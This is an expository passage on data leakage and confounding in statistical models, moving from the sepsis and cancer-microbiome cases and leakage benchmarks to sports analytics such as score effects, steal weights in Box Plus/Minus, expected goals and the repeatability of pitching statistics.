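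In *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds* (Becker's Hospital Review), Epic replied that other organisations had used the same model in different workflows and published evidence that it improved patients' outcomes. The alerts might do so by speeding up treatment, even when a doctor already suspects sepsis. An AUC can't test this, but a comparison of patients treated with and without the alerts could.

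### The cancer microbiome study

People put the outcome into the sepsis model's inputs, but data processing can also do this, as it did in a well-known cancer study. In 2020, Gregory Poore, Rob Knight and colleagues reported in *Nature* that they had searched sequencing data from 18,116 samples across 33 types of cancer for microbial DNA. Models trained on the results could tell many of the cancers apart almost perfectly, which raised hopes of diagnosing cancer from microbial DNA in the blood.

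In 2023 Abraham Gihawi, Steven Salzberg and colleagues reported two serious errors. First, some of the bacterial reference genomes contained stretches of human DNA, so the software had counted millions of human fragments as bacterial. Second, the normalisation, which was meant to make samples from different laboratories comparable, had given each type of cancer its own numerical signature, even for microbes that the software had not detected at all. For example, the raw count for a virus known from shrimp was zero in almost every sample, but its normalised values set adrenal cancer apart from the other cancers.

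A simple calculation shows how zeros can become a signature. The first step of the study's normalisation, a standard method called voom, converts a count r in a sample with R counted fragments into

log₂((r + 0.5) / (R + 1) × 1,000,000)

The 0.5 is there because zero has no logarithm. Suppose a microbe has a count of zero in every sample, and each sample has a million counted fragments for one cancer and four million for another. The normalised value is then −1 for the first cancer and −3 for the second, so a model can separate the two perfectly using a microbe found in neither. Later adjustments for the sequencing centre can create further differences, because the centres handled different mixtures of cancers.

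Held-out samples could not reveal this error, because they had gone through the same normalisation and had the same signatures. Shuffling the cancer labels after normalisation would not have revealed it either, because the signatures matched the cancers and a model would have scored far better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones. A more useful check is to train a model only on microbes with a raw count of zero. If the model does better than guessing, the processing has added the signal.

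The original team defended their conclusions with a new analysis, but *Nature* retracted the paper in June 2024. Tumours may still have distinctive microbes, but the near-perfect accuracy was not evidence that they do.

### How much each mistake adds

Most normalisation is far less dangerous. Two benchmarks from 2026 measured the effect of common mistakes by running a correct workflow and a leaky one, identical except for the mistake, on the same data. Simon Roth's *Which Leakage Types Matter?* used 2,047 datasets, the typical one with about 1,900 cases and 18 inputs. Ankit Sharma's *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal* used eight datasets, two of them artificial, and three types of model. The table gives the average rise in AUC in points, where one point is 0.01.

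| Mistake | Roth | Sharma |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaling inputs using all the data | 0.0 | −0.01 |
| Filling gaps with medians from all the data | | −0.11 |
| Copying some test cases into the training data | 1.3 to 2.6 | 1.52 |
| Choosing inputs on all the data | 0.1 or 1.8 | 1.93 |
| Target encoding on all the data | 2.1 | 2.42 |
| Keeping the best of ten models on the test data | 4.0 | |

Rescaling the data before splitting it made almost no difference in either benchmark, though textbooks often warn against it. Roth tried nine variations on this kind of mistake, and none raised the AUC by more than 0.005. One that chained several steps together lowered it by 0.007. Adding a few hundred test cases to the training cases hardly changes a column's mean, and calculating the mean doesn't involve the labels. The cancer study's normalisation was different because it adjusted each sample according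 to properties that varied between cancers.

Filling in missing values invalidated three of the papers on civil war, although this step also looks harmless in the table. Sharma deleted values at random and filled every gap in a column with the same median. More complex methods estimate each missing value from the rest of the row, so if the row includes the outcome, the estimate can contain information about it.

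The damage from copied cases depends on the model. In Sharma's benchmark, copying a fifth of the test cases into the training data added 2.55 points for random forests but only 0.65 for logistic regression. A random forest can memorise individual cases, while logistic regression has to fit one set of weights to all of them.

Keeping the model with the best test score had the largest average effect, but part of that effect is legitimate, because some models really are better than others and could have been found without using the test data. Roth's correct workflow picked one model at random, while the leaky one tried ten and kept the one that scored best on the test data. To estimate the part due to luck, Roth retrained the same model with different random seeds, the numbers that control random choices during training. A new seed shouldn't make a model better on average, so any gain from picking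 the best seed is luck. On this estimate, luck accounts for about 90% of the gain with 2,000 cases but only 10% with 10,000.

The 90% figure is doubtful because it relies on gains of around 0.05 from picking the best of ten seeds. In another experiment, Roth found a gain of only 0.016 for random forests and none for logistic regression. With those figures, luck would account for less than half. Either way, the winner's test score is too high, and the modeller needs new data to find out by how much.

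Roth also compared random splits with splits that train only on earlier cases, using 14 datasets with genuine timestamps. Scores were 0.023 higher on average with random splits, but they rose in only eight of the datasets. In a card-fraud dataset, the rise was 0.12 on a sample of 20,000 transactions but only 0.013 on the full data. Averages like these are a poor guide to the effect in a particular dataset.

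Choosing inputs on all the data added almost nothing in one part of Roth's study and nearly two points in Sharma's, mostly because the number of inputs relative to cases differed. Roth found an average rise of 0.001 on 72 ordinary datasets with few inputs, and 0.018 on 49 datasets with more than one input for every ten cases. Sharma added at least 150 columns of random numbers to each of eight datasets, which gave seven of them more than one input for every ten cases. Fisher's iris data, for example, went from four inputs to 154 for 150 flowers, and choosing inputs on all the data added 4.94 points.

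The ratio of inputs to cases is only a rough guide, because a small dataset is riskier than a large one with the same ratio. For example, two datasets might each have one input for every ten cases. By the formula √(2 ln(m)/n), the largest chance correlation is 0.21 with m = 10 useless inputs and n = 100 cases, but 0.04 with m = 1,000 and n = 10,000.

Neither benchmark tested inputs recorded after the outcome, which can do much more damage. *bioLeak* (Korkmaz, 2026) reports simulations in which no legitimate input was related to the outcome. Adding a noisy copy of the outcome to the inputs raised the AUC from 0.50 to 0.99.

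### Target encoding

Target encoding replaces a category with the average outcome of its members. Suppose a lender wants to predict which borrowers will default, and one column gives each borrower's employer. There may be thousands of employers, too many to estimate a separate coefficient for each. The modeller can replace each employer with the share of its employees who defaulted, so the column needs only one coefficient.

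If the modeller calculates these shares before splitting the data, each test borrower's own result becomes part of an input. Each case's result has a weight of 1/c in a category with c cases, so one default raises an employer's share by 0.5 if two borrowers work there, but by only 0.02 if fifty do.

The leak can make a useless column look valuable. Suppose half of all borrowers default and employer is unrelated to default. The encoded column alone would have an AUC of 0.875 with two borrowers per employer, and still about 0.58 with fifty.

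Sharma tested this by adding a random category to each dataset and varying its size. The figures are the average rise in the AUC of a logistic regression that also used the dataset's other inputs.

| Cases per category | Rise in AUC, in points |
|---|---|
| 2 | 5.87 |
| 5 | 2.87 |
| 10 | 1.24 |
| 20 | 0.84 |
| 50 | 0.61 |

Sharma correctly attributes the decline to the weight of 1/c, but that weight alone would imply a 25-fold fall between the first row and the last, and the actual fall is about tenfold. The share also becomes less noisy as the category grows, so the small contribution from a case's own result remains partly detectable.

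The average AUC rise of 2.42 points in the main experiment, which had about five cases per category, comes largely from two datasets with rises of 9.79 and 4.40 points. The other six averaged about 0.9. Several of these were so easy to predict that the AUC had little room to rise. Roth's similar figure of 2.1 points is better evidence that the problem is common, because it comes from 1,208 datasets with real categories.

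To encode categories safely as average outcomes, the modeller calculates the averages for test cases from the training cases alone. For each training case, the modeller leaves that case's own outcome out of the average. Otherwise the model learns to rely on a column that contains the answer during training but not afterwards, and it does badly on new cases.

### Detection tools and reporting sheets

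Programs can automate parts of the audit. Roth cites one that follows training and test data through a modeller's code and flags places where they mix, with 93% of its warnings correct. It can find a scaler fitted before the data were split, but it can't tell that a column lists drugs prescribed after the diagnosis, because the code handles that column like any other.

The bioLeak package instead examines the data and predictions. It keeps related cases together when it splits the data, and searches for duplicates and for inputs that predict the outcome too well. Korkmaz tested it on artificial data with no real signal, adding one of four leaks each time: a noisy copy of the outcome, the average outcome for each patient, the average outcome for each laboratory batch, or a future measurement, which carried no information in this setting. The scan that checks inputs one at a time flagged the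 noisy copy in all 50 runs and never flagged the others. A second scan, which combines the inputs, gave a warning in 74% of the leaky runs, close to the most that could be expected, and in 6% of the clean ones.

The second scan is less useful on real data, because it also reacts to legitimate inputs. When Korkmaz added a real signal, the scan gave a warning every time, even without a leak. The single-input scan misses moderate leaks, because it flags an input only if its AUC reaches 0.95. In a test on 2,015 samples from ovarian cancer patients, Korkmaz added a noisier copy of the outcome, which had an AUC of 0.77 on its own. Lowering the threshold would catch this copy but also flag many good medical predictors. Adding the copy and two weaker leaks raised the model's AUC from 0.717 to 0.810.

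The search for duplicates found a problem that nobody had planted. Even when the package held out one whole study at a time, more than 21,000 pairs of nearly identical samples had one sample in the training data and the other in the test data. Korkmaz argues that these pairs did not inflate the score in this case, but pairs divided this way could. The number of pairs depends on how similar two samples must be to count as duplicates.

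Reporting sheets rely on people's knowledge instead. Kapoor and Narayanan's model info sheet has 21 questions, which ask researchers to argue that the training and test data are separate, that every input is legitimate, and that the test cases represent the population of interest. They report that the sheet would have exposed the leaks in all four papers on civil war, though this test favours the sheet because they already knew what the errors were. REFORMS, a 32-item checklist agreed on by 19 researchers, also covers how to describe a study's aims, data and uncertainty.

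A sheet can contain wrong answers, and a reviewer can't check them without the code and data. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge this, and add that subtle leaks may go unnoticed where neither the researchers nor the reviewers know much about machine learning. Knowing the subject is just as important. Someone filling in a sheet for the sepsis model could truthfully write that every input was available at the time of prediction, but a reviewer would have to know how doctors order blood cultures to see the problem.

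## Telling causes from consequences: examples from sport

Doctors ordered antibiotics because they suspected sepsis, so a model that used those orders seemed to predict sepsis. Many sports statistics have the same weakness, because they record how teams and players respond to the way a match is going. This is easier to check in sport, since the records usually show the score at the time of each play.

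### Running plays and score effects

In Rudy's figures for the National Football League, only 2.0 of the winners' 7.6 extra running plays per match came before the fourth quarter. Some of the later ones are meant only to use up time. Once a team has almost won, its quarterback often takes the ball and kneels, which counts as a running play in the official statistics.

A coach who took the full-match model as causal would expect far too much from running. If we draw a logistic curve through the two points that Rudy reports, the chance of winning rises from 44% with 25 running plays to 63% with 30, and a gain of 19 percentage points is implausibly large for five more plays.

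Even the difference of 2.0 probably overstates the benefit of running, because some teams are well ahead by half-time. A stricter check keeps only plays made while the score was close, say within seven points. It also compares the share of plays that were runs rather than the number, because a team that has the ball more often makes more plays of every kind. But this check can understate the benefit, because if running does help, a team that runs well will soon be more than seven points ahead and its later plays will drop out of the sample. Using only the first quarter avoids most of this problem, since every match starts level. Teams with good runners would still choose to run more, and that bias would go away only if coaches deliberately varied how often their teams ran.

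Shot counts in ice hockey and soccer have a similar problem, which analysts call score effects. A team that is behind takes risks to score, while a team that is ahead can concentrate on defending, so the losing team tends to take more shots. Shot counts therefore make losing teams look better than they are, unlike running plays, which make winning teams look better.

Suppose a strong team is ahead for 50% of its playing time, level for 30% and behind for 20%. A weak team is ahead for 20%, level for 30% and behind for 50%. If shots come at the same overall rate whatever the score, their shares of the shots might look like this:

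| Team | When ahead | When level | When behind | Whole season |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 48% | 54% | 60% | 52.2% |
| Weak | 46% | 52% | 58% | 53.8% |

The strong team takes a larger share of the shots when behind, level or ahead, but a smaller share over the season, because it spends less time behind. Counting only the shots taken when the score is level ranks the teams correctly but discards 70% of the playing time. An analyst can use all of the playing time by calculating each team's share in each of the three situations, then averaging those shares with the same weights for every team.

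The score also affects the quality of shots. *Biases in Expected Goals Models Confound Finishing Ability* (Davis and Robberechts, 2024) gives the example of soccer players who, near the end of a match, attempt long-range shots they would not normally try because their team needs a goal.

Daniel Myers, who created the basketball player rating Box Plus/Minus (BPM), explains in the forum thread *Reconstructing Box Plus/Minus* that Jeremias Engelmann found teams play worse when ahead and better when behind. For every point of its lead, a team does about 0.35 points worse per 100 possessions. Myers assumes that half of this is due to the opponents, and corrects for the other half. The 2017 Cleveland team had an average lead of about 1.4 points, so the correction is 0.35/2 × 1.4, or about 0.24, which raises its rating from +3.0 to +3.24. The correction is small over a season, but a team with a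 20-point lead would play about 7 points per 100 possessions worse than when the score is level.

### Steals in Box Plus/Minus

In a steal, a defender takes the ball from the other team. BPM gives steals more weight than the points they directly produce would justify, because of how Myers fitted it.

BPM estimates how many points a player adds per 100 possessions, compared with an average player. Its inputs come from the box score, the summary of each player's points, rebounds, steals and so on. Its target is another rating, regularised adjusted plus-minus (RAPM), which doesn't use the box score. To calculate RAPM, analysts divide every match into the stretches between substitutions and record the points margin in each. They then regress the margin on which players were on the court, with a penalty that pulls the ratings towards zero, because the effects of players who are usually on the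 court together are hard to separate. RAPM can therefore reflect useful play that nobody counts, but it is noisy. Myers regressed it on the box-score statistics to find a weight for each. According to a Sports Reference post, *Adding Box Plus/Minus (BPM) to College Basketball* (sean, 2015), the first version of BPM used 14 years of RAPM.

The target must not already contain steals. FanSided's *Deconstructing a new SportVU metric part 1* (2015) points out that ESPN's Real Plus-Minus contains them, so a model trained to predict that rating will give steals a positive weight whatever they are worth. In *RAPM Prior Improvements*, Myers tries to keep box-score data out of the target to avoid this leakage.

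Paine (2009), in *BBR Mailbag*, published the weights of Statistical Plus/Minus, a forerunner of BPM. One more steal per 40 minutes added 2.33 to a player's rating, compared with 0.90 for one more blocked shot. A team has 75 to 80 possessions in 40 minutes, so if the rating is in points per 100 possessions, as BPM is, each steal counted for about 1.8 points.

The direct value of a steal is lower than its fitted weight. A possession is worth about 1 point, so a steal deprives the opponents of about that much. It also leads to easier shots. FanSided's *Gambling for Steals* (2015) estimates that shots taken straight after a steal are worth 1.18 points each, compared with 0.98 for other shots. Adding this difference to the value of the possession makes a steal worth about 1.2 points if the player gets all the credit. Myers would usually assign half of that to the opponents for losing the ball,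 which leaves 0.6 points for the steal, a third of the fitted weight.

Myers argues in the *Reconstructing Box Plus/Minus* thread that a steal can be worth more than a possession because it indicates defensive activity on other possessions too. A player who often steals the ball probably also knocks passes away and forces opponents into bad ones, and the box score records neither. FanSided's *Deconstructing a new SportVU metric part 2* (2015) reports that steals correlate reasonably well with deflections. A reader of Paine's post added that the official scorer often credits a steal to the player who ends up with the ball, not the one who knocked it loose.

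Another reader suggested testing this idea by adding a measure of the missing quality and seeing whether the weight on steals falls. *How to build an NBA box-score metric* fits weights to ten years of RAPM with much richer data. The strongest positive signs of good defence were forcing misses near the basket, rebounding missed two-point shots, drawing charges (fouls by an attacker who runs into a defender) and blocking shots that the defence then recovers. Steals are not among them, as we would expect if they had been standing in for other defensive play. But this model also covers different seasons and puts its inputs on a different scale, so the comparison is only suggestive.

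The argument became public in 2014, when Benjamin Morris of FiveThirtyEight wrote that a steal is "worth nine points". Statisticator's *One stat to rule them all?* (2015) illustrates the claim by comparing a player who averages 25 points and one steal with one who averages 16 points and two steals. The claim is that one more steal is as strong a sign of a good player as nine more points, not that a steal produces nine points. In Paine's formula, one more steal raises the rating as much as about four more points from the same number of shots.

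Statisticator plotted steals per game against Real Plus-Minus for the 30 players with the most steals in 2013–14 and found no strong correlation. This is weak evidence against Morris, because players who all have many steals differ little in their steal rates, which makes any correlation hard to see.

Other weights in these models also make sense only as indirect signals. In Paine's formula, ten more minutes per match add about 1.0 to a player's rating, because coaches give good players more time. The first version of BPM similarly treated a player who played a lot but had few statistics as a good defender. Lynch (2020), in *Introducing BPM 2.0*, explains that the new version no longer does this, nor does it treat players with few rebounds as bad defenders. Instead, it treats many steals on a good defensive team as a sign of a good defender. Partly for that reason, the defensive rating of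 John Stockton, who holds the career record for steals, rose from −0.9 to +1.9. Lynch warns that the defensive ratings are less precise than the offensive ones because the box score records so little defence.

*How to build an NBA box-score metric* found that players who block few shots tend to be better on offense. Blocking shots does not make anyone worse at scoring, but tall players who can't pass or shoot may reach the league only because they protect the basket. Among NBA players, blocking many shots is therefore a sign of weak offensive skills.

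The weight on an indirect signal can change sign from one model to the next. Paine's formula gives personal fouls a positive weight. FanSided's *Introducing DRE a hopefully better simple metric* (2015) leaves them out because they did not significantly help predict RAPM. Myers gave them a negative weight in the new BPM, and when somebody asked why, the answer was "It fit well...". Each weight means something slightly different because the models have different inputs, but a player could not learn from the weights whether to foul more or less.

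A fitted weight can also be lower than the direct value. A team recovers about 30% of its own missed shots, so after a miss it can expect 0.3 points. An offensive rebound raises that to 1 point, a gain of 0.7. In the *Reconstructing Box Plus/Minus* thread, the calculation gives half of this gain, or 0.35 points, to the rebounder's team, but the regression gives the rebounder only 0.18. Myers thinks offensive rebounds depend more on what a coach asks a player to do than on the player's ability.

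Giving steals extra weight is defensible if the purpose is to estimate how good a player is, because the rating is supposed to include unrecorded defence and steals are among the few traces of it in the box score. BPM also limits the damage from a wrong weight. It adds the same constant to every player on a team so that their ratings match the team's actual results, adjusted for its average lead. Myers says in the same thread that the statistics only help to divide the credit among team-mates. Suppose the weight is 1.8, the same five players are on the court all season, and the team's results stay the same. If one player makes one more steal per 100 possessions, his rating rises by 1.44 and the other four each lose 0.36. If all five make one more, no rating changes.

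As advice to players, the weight is risky. A defender who reaches for the ball and misses is out of position, which helps the opponents. Suppose a failed attempt raises the opponents' expected score on that possession by 0.3 points. If an attempt succeeds with probability p, it changes the expected margin by

1.2p − 0.3(1 − p)

This is positive only if p is above 20%. A player who thought a steal was worth 1.8 points would go for the ball whenever p was above 14%. At 15%, the team would lose about 7.5 points for every 100 attempts.

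FanSided sets out a similar calculation, but had no data on how often steal attempts succeed or how many points failures give away. It guesses that going for a steal is worthwhile unless success is very unlikely. The fitted weight cannot settle this, because it does not show what would happen if the same players took more risks. It reflects the failed attempts that players already make, which lower their RAPM by giving away points.

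### Expected goals and the "big chance" tag

Soccer matches have so few goals that luck often decides them, so analysts also look at the quality of each team's shots. Expected goals (xG) is the estimated chance that a shot scores, and it comes from a model trained on thousands of past shots to predict whether each one was a goal. Davis and Robberechts use a logistic regression trained on 43,110 shots from open play in Europe's five biggest leagues in 2015/16. Its inputs are the shot's position, its distance from the centre of the goal, the angle to the goal, and the body part used (foot, head or other). Adding up the xG of each shot gives a total for a player or team, so three shots with xG of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.60 give 0.75 expected goals.

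These inputs omit a lot, such as where the defenders were standing. Opta, a company that records match data, therefore also includes a judgement by the people who code its matches as an input to its xG model. They tag a shot as a "big chance" if the player "should reasonably be expected to score", usually when facing only the goalkeeper or from very close range, with a clear path to goal and no more than moderate pressure. All penalties count as big chances.

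Opta does not say in its definitions whether the coders have already seen how the shot ended. If they have, the tag could reflect hindsight bias, which is people's tendency to overestimate how predictable an outcome was once they know it. The same chance may look easier to coders if the striker scored than if the striker missed, and the tag would then leak information about the outcome into the model.

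Suppose 1,000 shots are identical and each has a 20% chance of scoring, so there are 200 goals and 800 misses. Coders who know the results tag half of the goals but only a quarter of the misses. Goals then make up 100 of the 300 tagged shots and 100 of the 700 untagged ones. A model trained on these data gives the tagged shots an xG of 0.33 and the rest 0.14, though all the shots were equally good. Its AUC is 0.625, although a model using only what was known before the shot could do no better than 0.5. The tag would also look useful in held-out matches, because the same coders tagged those too.

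In this example, the total xG is still 200, but goals have an average xG of 0.238 and misses 0.190. Each extra goal therefore raises the scorer's xG by about 0.05, which makes a player's goals above expectation appear about 5% smaller than they really are. The effect on a single match could be larger, since one tag can move a shot from 0.14 to 0.33.

Real big chances should go in more often than other shots, so a higher scoring rate among tagged shots is not evidence of hindsight bias. To measure the bias, Opta could show a second group of coders the same videos, stopped just before each shot. If the usual coders tag more of the goals than the second group does, but not more of the misses, knowing the result is influencing their judgement. A modeller who has tracking data can avoid relying on the tag by using the positions of the defenders and goalkeeper at the moment of the shot instead.

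### Finishing skill and the average player

Analysts also use xG to measure finishing, the skill of turning chances into goals. They add up the difference between the result and the xG for each of a player's N shots:

GAX = Σ (Gᵢ − xGᵢ)

GAX stands for goals above expectation, and Gᵢ is 1 for a goal and 0 for a miss. The measure assumes that xG is the chance that an average player would score. But good finishers take more shots than bad ones, so they supply more of the training data. Suppose ordinary players score 10% of their shots from a certain spot, excellent finishers score 15%, and the excellent finishers take 40% of the shots from there. The model learns an xG of 0.12. Over 100 shots, an excellent finisher then appears three goals better than average instead of five, and an ordinary player appears two goals worse than average.

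Davis and Robberechts measured the size of this effect with Lionel Messi, who scored 375 goals from 1,862 open-play shots in their data. They trained an xG model without Messi's shots, then added simulated shots by players who finish 25% better than average. With 4,000 of these in the training data, Messi's GAX fell from 127.6 to 120.8.

Their correction uses multi-calibration, a technique from research on fairness in machine learning. They divided players into three groups by how often they shoot and three by position (defender, midfielder or attacker), making nine combinations. They then adjusted the model's predictions separately for each combination so that, for example, about 20% of its shots with an xG of 0.2 go in. An analyst can then estimate how many goals each kind of player would have scored from Messi's shots. Averaging the nine results, weighted by the number of players of each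 kind, gives a new estimate for the average player.

| Comparison | Expected goals from Messi's shots | Messi's GAX |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 247.4 | 127.6 |
| Attackers who shoot often | 274.3 | 100.7 |
| New average player | 225.0 | 150.0 |

Messi's GAX is about 17% higher against the new average player than in the standard model. But part of this increase comes from the choice of comparison, because the new average gives a defender who rarely shoots as much weight as a striker. Against other attackers who shoot often, Messi's GAX is lower than in the standard model.

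Analysts who use the correction may also mistake good chances for good finishing. Davis and Robberechts found that players who shoot often score more from every distance, with both foot and head, and they take this as evidence of skill. But these players may also face weaker defending at the same distance, particularly if they play for strong teams, and the basic model doesn't account for defenders. An analyst would need to compare frequent and infrequent shooters on chances with the same defenders and goalkeeper in the way to separate the two explanations.

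The correction barely changes how most players rank. Davis and Robberechts applied it to the 63 players who scored at least five goals in the 2015/16 Premier League season. In the standard model, 50 of them beat their xG, by an average of 16.7%. After the correction, 51 did, by an average of 20.0%. The bias therefore matters more for estimating how much finishers differ in skill than for ranking them.

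A more accurate xG model could make the bias worse. StatsBomb, another data company, has a more complex model, and only 47 of the 63 players beat its xG, by an average of 12.8%. Davis and Robberechts suggest that a flexible model with more inputs can learn more about who tends to take each kind of shot, so its xG includes more of the good finishers' skill. The lower figure could also simply mean that StatsBomb's model is better at estimating how hard each chance was.

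Which shots are counted can affect a measure of finishing skill more than which expected-goals (xG) model is used. Riyad Mahrez scored 14.6 more goals than his xG over five Premier League seasons, but only 9.0 more when the 17 shots that another player deflected are excluded. Paul Pogba scored 17 goals from shots with a total xG of 20.9, which suggests he is a poor finisher, but he did better than expected from long range. Goals above expectation (GAX), the difference between goals and xG, is also very noisy over a single season, even for players who shoot often.

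Davis and Robberechts recommend choosing the model according to its use. Standard xG is suitable for identifying which positions are good to shoot from and which players get into them. Measuring finishing skill requires leaving out who is shooting and weighting the training data to represent a stated kind of average player. A coach deciding whether a particular player should shoot from 25 metres needs that player's own chance of scoring, so the model should include who is shooting.

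## Testing whether a sports statistic measures skill

A striker who scores five more goals than expected may be a good finisher or may have been lucky. Skill, unlike luck, mostly lasts from one match to the next, so an analyst can look for skill by measuring the same players twice and checking how closely the two sets of figures agree.

### Repeatability and shrinkage

The usual check correlates players' figures in one season with their figures in the next. Another splits a single season in two and correlates the halves. According to WikiEducator's *Sport Informatics and Analytics/Performance Monitoring/Expected Goals*, Brian Macdonald split seasons into odd- and even-numbered games in a 2012 study of ice hockey, because trades and injuries can make a team's second half unlike its first. Luck affects half a season's figure more than a full season's, so a correlation of r between the halves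 understates the reliability of the full season's figure. The standard correction is 2r/(1 + r), which turns 0.5 into 0.67.

Suppose each figure is a lasting true level plus luck, and the luck is independent each time. The expected correlation between two measurements is then

reliability = variance of true levels / (variance of true levels + variance of luck)

Reliability also determines how far to trust a single figure. The best estimate of a team's true level is

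average + reliability × (observed figure − average)

Statisticians call this shrinkage, because it pulls every figure towards the average. Shot share has a reliability of 0.67 in the invented league, so a team 1.5 above average has an estimated true level 1.0 above average, and the other 0.5 is probably luck.

Forecasts also need shrinkage, which means moving last season's figures toward the league average. Suppose a statistic has a correlation of 0.4 from one season to the next and the same spread in both. If a forecaster repeats last season's figures, the average squared error is 1.2 times the statistic's variance. Forecasting the league average for everyone lowers the error to 1.0 times the variance. The best amount of shrinkage, which moves each figure 60% of the way to the league average, lowers it to 0.84 times the variance.

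### Stability, discrimination and independence

A low correlation between seasons can mean that each season's figures are mostly luck, or that the players' true levels change. Franks, D'Amour and colleagues (2016), in *Meta-Analytics*, measure the two separately. Discrimination is the share of the differences between players within a season that is not luck:

discrimination = 1 − (chance variance / variance between players)

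To estimate the chance variance, they draw a team's games at random, with repeats, to make artificial seasons, and measure how much each player's figure varies among them. Stability is how constant a player's true level is across seasons:

stability = 1 − (variance across a player's seasons − chance variance) / (total variance − chance variance)

The third measure, independence, is 1 − R², where R² is the share of a statistic's variance that the other available statistics can account for. (They first rescale every statistic to a normal distribution.)

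Suppose lasting differences between players have a variance of 6, real changes from year to year have a variance of 2, and luck has a variance of 4. Discrimination is 1 − 4/12, or 0.67, and stability is 1 − 2/8, or 0.75. The correlation between seasons is 6/12, or 0.5, which is the product of discrimination and stability.

Franks and colleagues applied the measures to 70 basketball statistics and 40 hockey statistics from 2000 onwards. In basketball, rebounds, blocks and assists scored well on both discrimination and stability. Free-throw percentage was very stable but didn't separate players well within a season. Three-point percentage, the share of long-range shots a player makes, scored worst on both, and luck accounted for more than half of the variation between players in a season. Steals were among the most independent statistics, with an independence score of about 0.40. Five popular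 overall ratings contained mostly the same information, since a single combined score could account for about three-quarters of their variation.

In hockey, hits, blocked shots and shots did well. Plus-minus is the number of goals a player's team scores minus the number it concedes while the player is on the ice. It discriminated poorly because goals are rare. Takeaways, the hockey equivalent of steals, had an independence of 0.73.

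Rebounds and blocks score high for separating basketball players, largely because tall players get more of both. Centres are all tall, so a team choosing between two of them would learn less from these statistics. Franks and colleagues recommend recalculating the measures within the relevant group of players.

They also tried to improve three-point percentage by shrinking each season's figure towards the player's career average, and both scores got better. Part of the gain in stability was guaranteed, though, because pulling all of a player's figures towards the same number makes them more alike even if that number is wrong.

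In *Meta-Analytics for Soccer*, ElHabr (2023) calculated discrimination and stability for 15 statistics in Europe's five biggest leagues. The table shows six of these statistics, including two that use expected goals (xG).

| Statistic | Discrimination | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| Shots per 90 minutes | 0.96 | 0.85 |
| xG per 90 minutes | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| Pass completion rate | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| Goals per 90 minutes | 0.83 | 0.80 |
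| Goals per shot | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Goals divided by xG | 0.18 | 0.70 |

The statistic in the last row is closest to finishing skill, and its discrimination is very low. Its stability of 0.70 is not very reassuring, because it describes only the 0.32 of variance left after subtracting the chance variance (1.35) from the total (1.67). A small error in either estimate would change the stability figure a lot. ElHabr measured variation across seasons only for players who stayed at the same club, so some of the stability in pass completion may come from the club's style of play.

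*Meta Metrics in Australian Football* (Carey, Matteo and colleagues, 2026) reports the same two measures for statistics from the 2015 to 2023 seasons.

### How much a pitcher controls

The best-known use of repeatability is in baseball. A pitcher throws to a batter, who may strike out, walk to first base, hit a home run or put the ball in play, where a fielder may or may not reach it in time. The traditional measure of a pitcher is earned run average (ERA), the runs allowed per nine innings, excluding runs the official scorer blames on fielding errors. ERA still depends on the fielders, because a slow fielder who never reaches the ball isn't charged with an error.

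In 2001 Voros McCracken, then a student, tried to separate pitching from fielding. In Baseball Prospectus' *Pitching and Defense*, McCracken concluded that there is "little if any difference" among major-league pitchers in preventing hits on balls in play. The statistic in question is

(hits − home runs) / (batters faced − home runs − walks − strikeouts − batters hit by a pitch)

Greg Maddux, one of the best pitchers of the time, had one of the lowest rates of hits allowed on balls in play in 1998, one of the highest in 1999 and a low one again in 2000. The rate of a pitcher's team-mates predicted his rate the next year better than his own did. McCracken also matched pitchers who had allowed many hits on balls in play with pitchers who had allowed few but were otherwise alike. A year later, the two groups had rates of 0.292 and 0.291 and identical ERAs.

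Good pitchers still allow fewer hits than bad ones, because they strike out more batters and so fewer balls are put in play.

McCracken's correlations came from only two seasons. In *Can pitchers prevent hits on balls in play?*, Tippett (2003) ran the same correlations on 7,486 pairs of consecutive seasons since 1913. The table also includes McCracken's figures, as *The Many Flavors of DIPS* (Davies and Basco, 2010) reports them.

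| Rate | McCracken | Tippett |
|---|---|---|
| Strikeouts | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| Walks | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| Home runs | 0.51 | 0.29 |
| Hits on balls in play | 0.15 | 0.16 |

Tippett confirmed the low correlation but rejected the conclusion. Charlie Hough threw the knuckleball, a slow pitch that moves unpredictably. Over his career he allowed 299 fewer hits than he would have at his team-mates' rate, a difference of more than six standard deviations. If only chance were involved, the luckiest of the 6,004 pitchers in the study should have differed by only about four. Among 351 pitchers with at least 6,000 balls in play, more than 12% had results that chance would produce less than 1% of the time.

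A low correlation and a real skill are compatible. Suppose a pitcher has 600 balls in play a season and 29% of them become hits. Luck alone gives that rate a standard deviation of about 1.85 percentage points. If pitchers' true rates have a standard deviation of 0.8 points, the reliability of one season is

0.8² / (0.8² + 1.85²) = 0.16

which matches the observed correlation. Over ten such seasons the luck shrinks to 0.59 points and the reliability rises to 0.65. McCracken was therefore nearly right about a single season, and Tippett was right about careers.

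Some of that 0.16 correlation comes from the pitcher's home park and fielders, which often stay the same from one year to the next. When Tippett compared pitchers with their own team-mates, the correlation fell to 0.09. This comparison may understate skill, because a good pitcher whose team-mates are also good looks average.

Tippett's evidence from career length is weaker. Pitchers who faced fewer than 1,000 batters allowed 15 more hits per 1,000 balls in play than their team-mates, and those who faced over 10,000 allowed three fewer. But a young pitcher who has bad luck is more likely to lose his job, so bad luck probably ended some of the short careers.

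McCracken later accepted that the differences were real, though "generally not very relevant". His 2002 revision lowered the expected rate by 0.010 for knuckleball pitchers and by 0.002 for left-handers. Other analysts found that pitchers have considerable control over whether batters hit the ball along the ground or into the air.

Piette, Braunstein and colleagues (2010), in *A Point-Mass Mixture Random Effects Model for Pitching Metrics*, fitted a model to 35 seasons of data to estimate what share of pitchers truly differ from the league average. For hits on balls in play, they estimated that 80% of starting pitchers do, but they could seldom identify which ones with confidence.

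Selection may also explain the small differences. A pitcher who gave up far more hits than others would never reach the major leagues. As FanGraphs' *Basic Pitching Metric Correlation 1955-2012, 2002-2012* points out, a low correlation can mean that players differ little in a skill, not that they have no control over the result.

### FIP and its rivals

Fielding-independent pitching (FIP), which the analyst Tom Tango popularised, estimates a pitcher's ERA without using balls in play:

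FIP = (13 × home runs + 3 × walks − 2 × strikeouts) / innings + C

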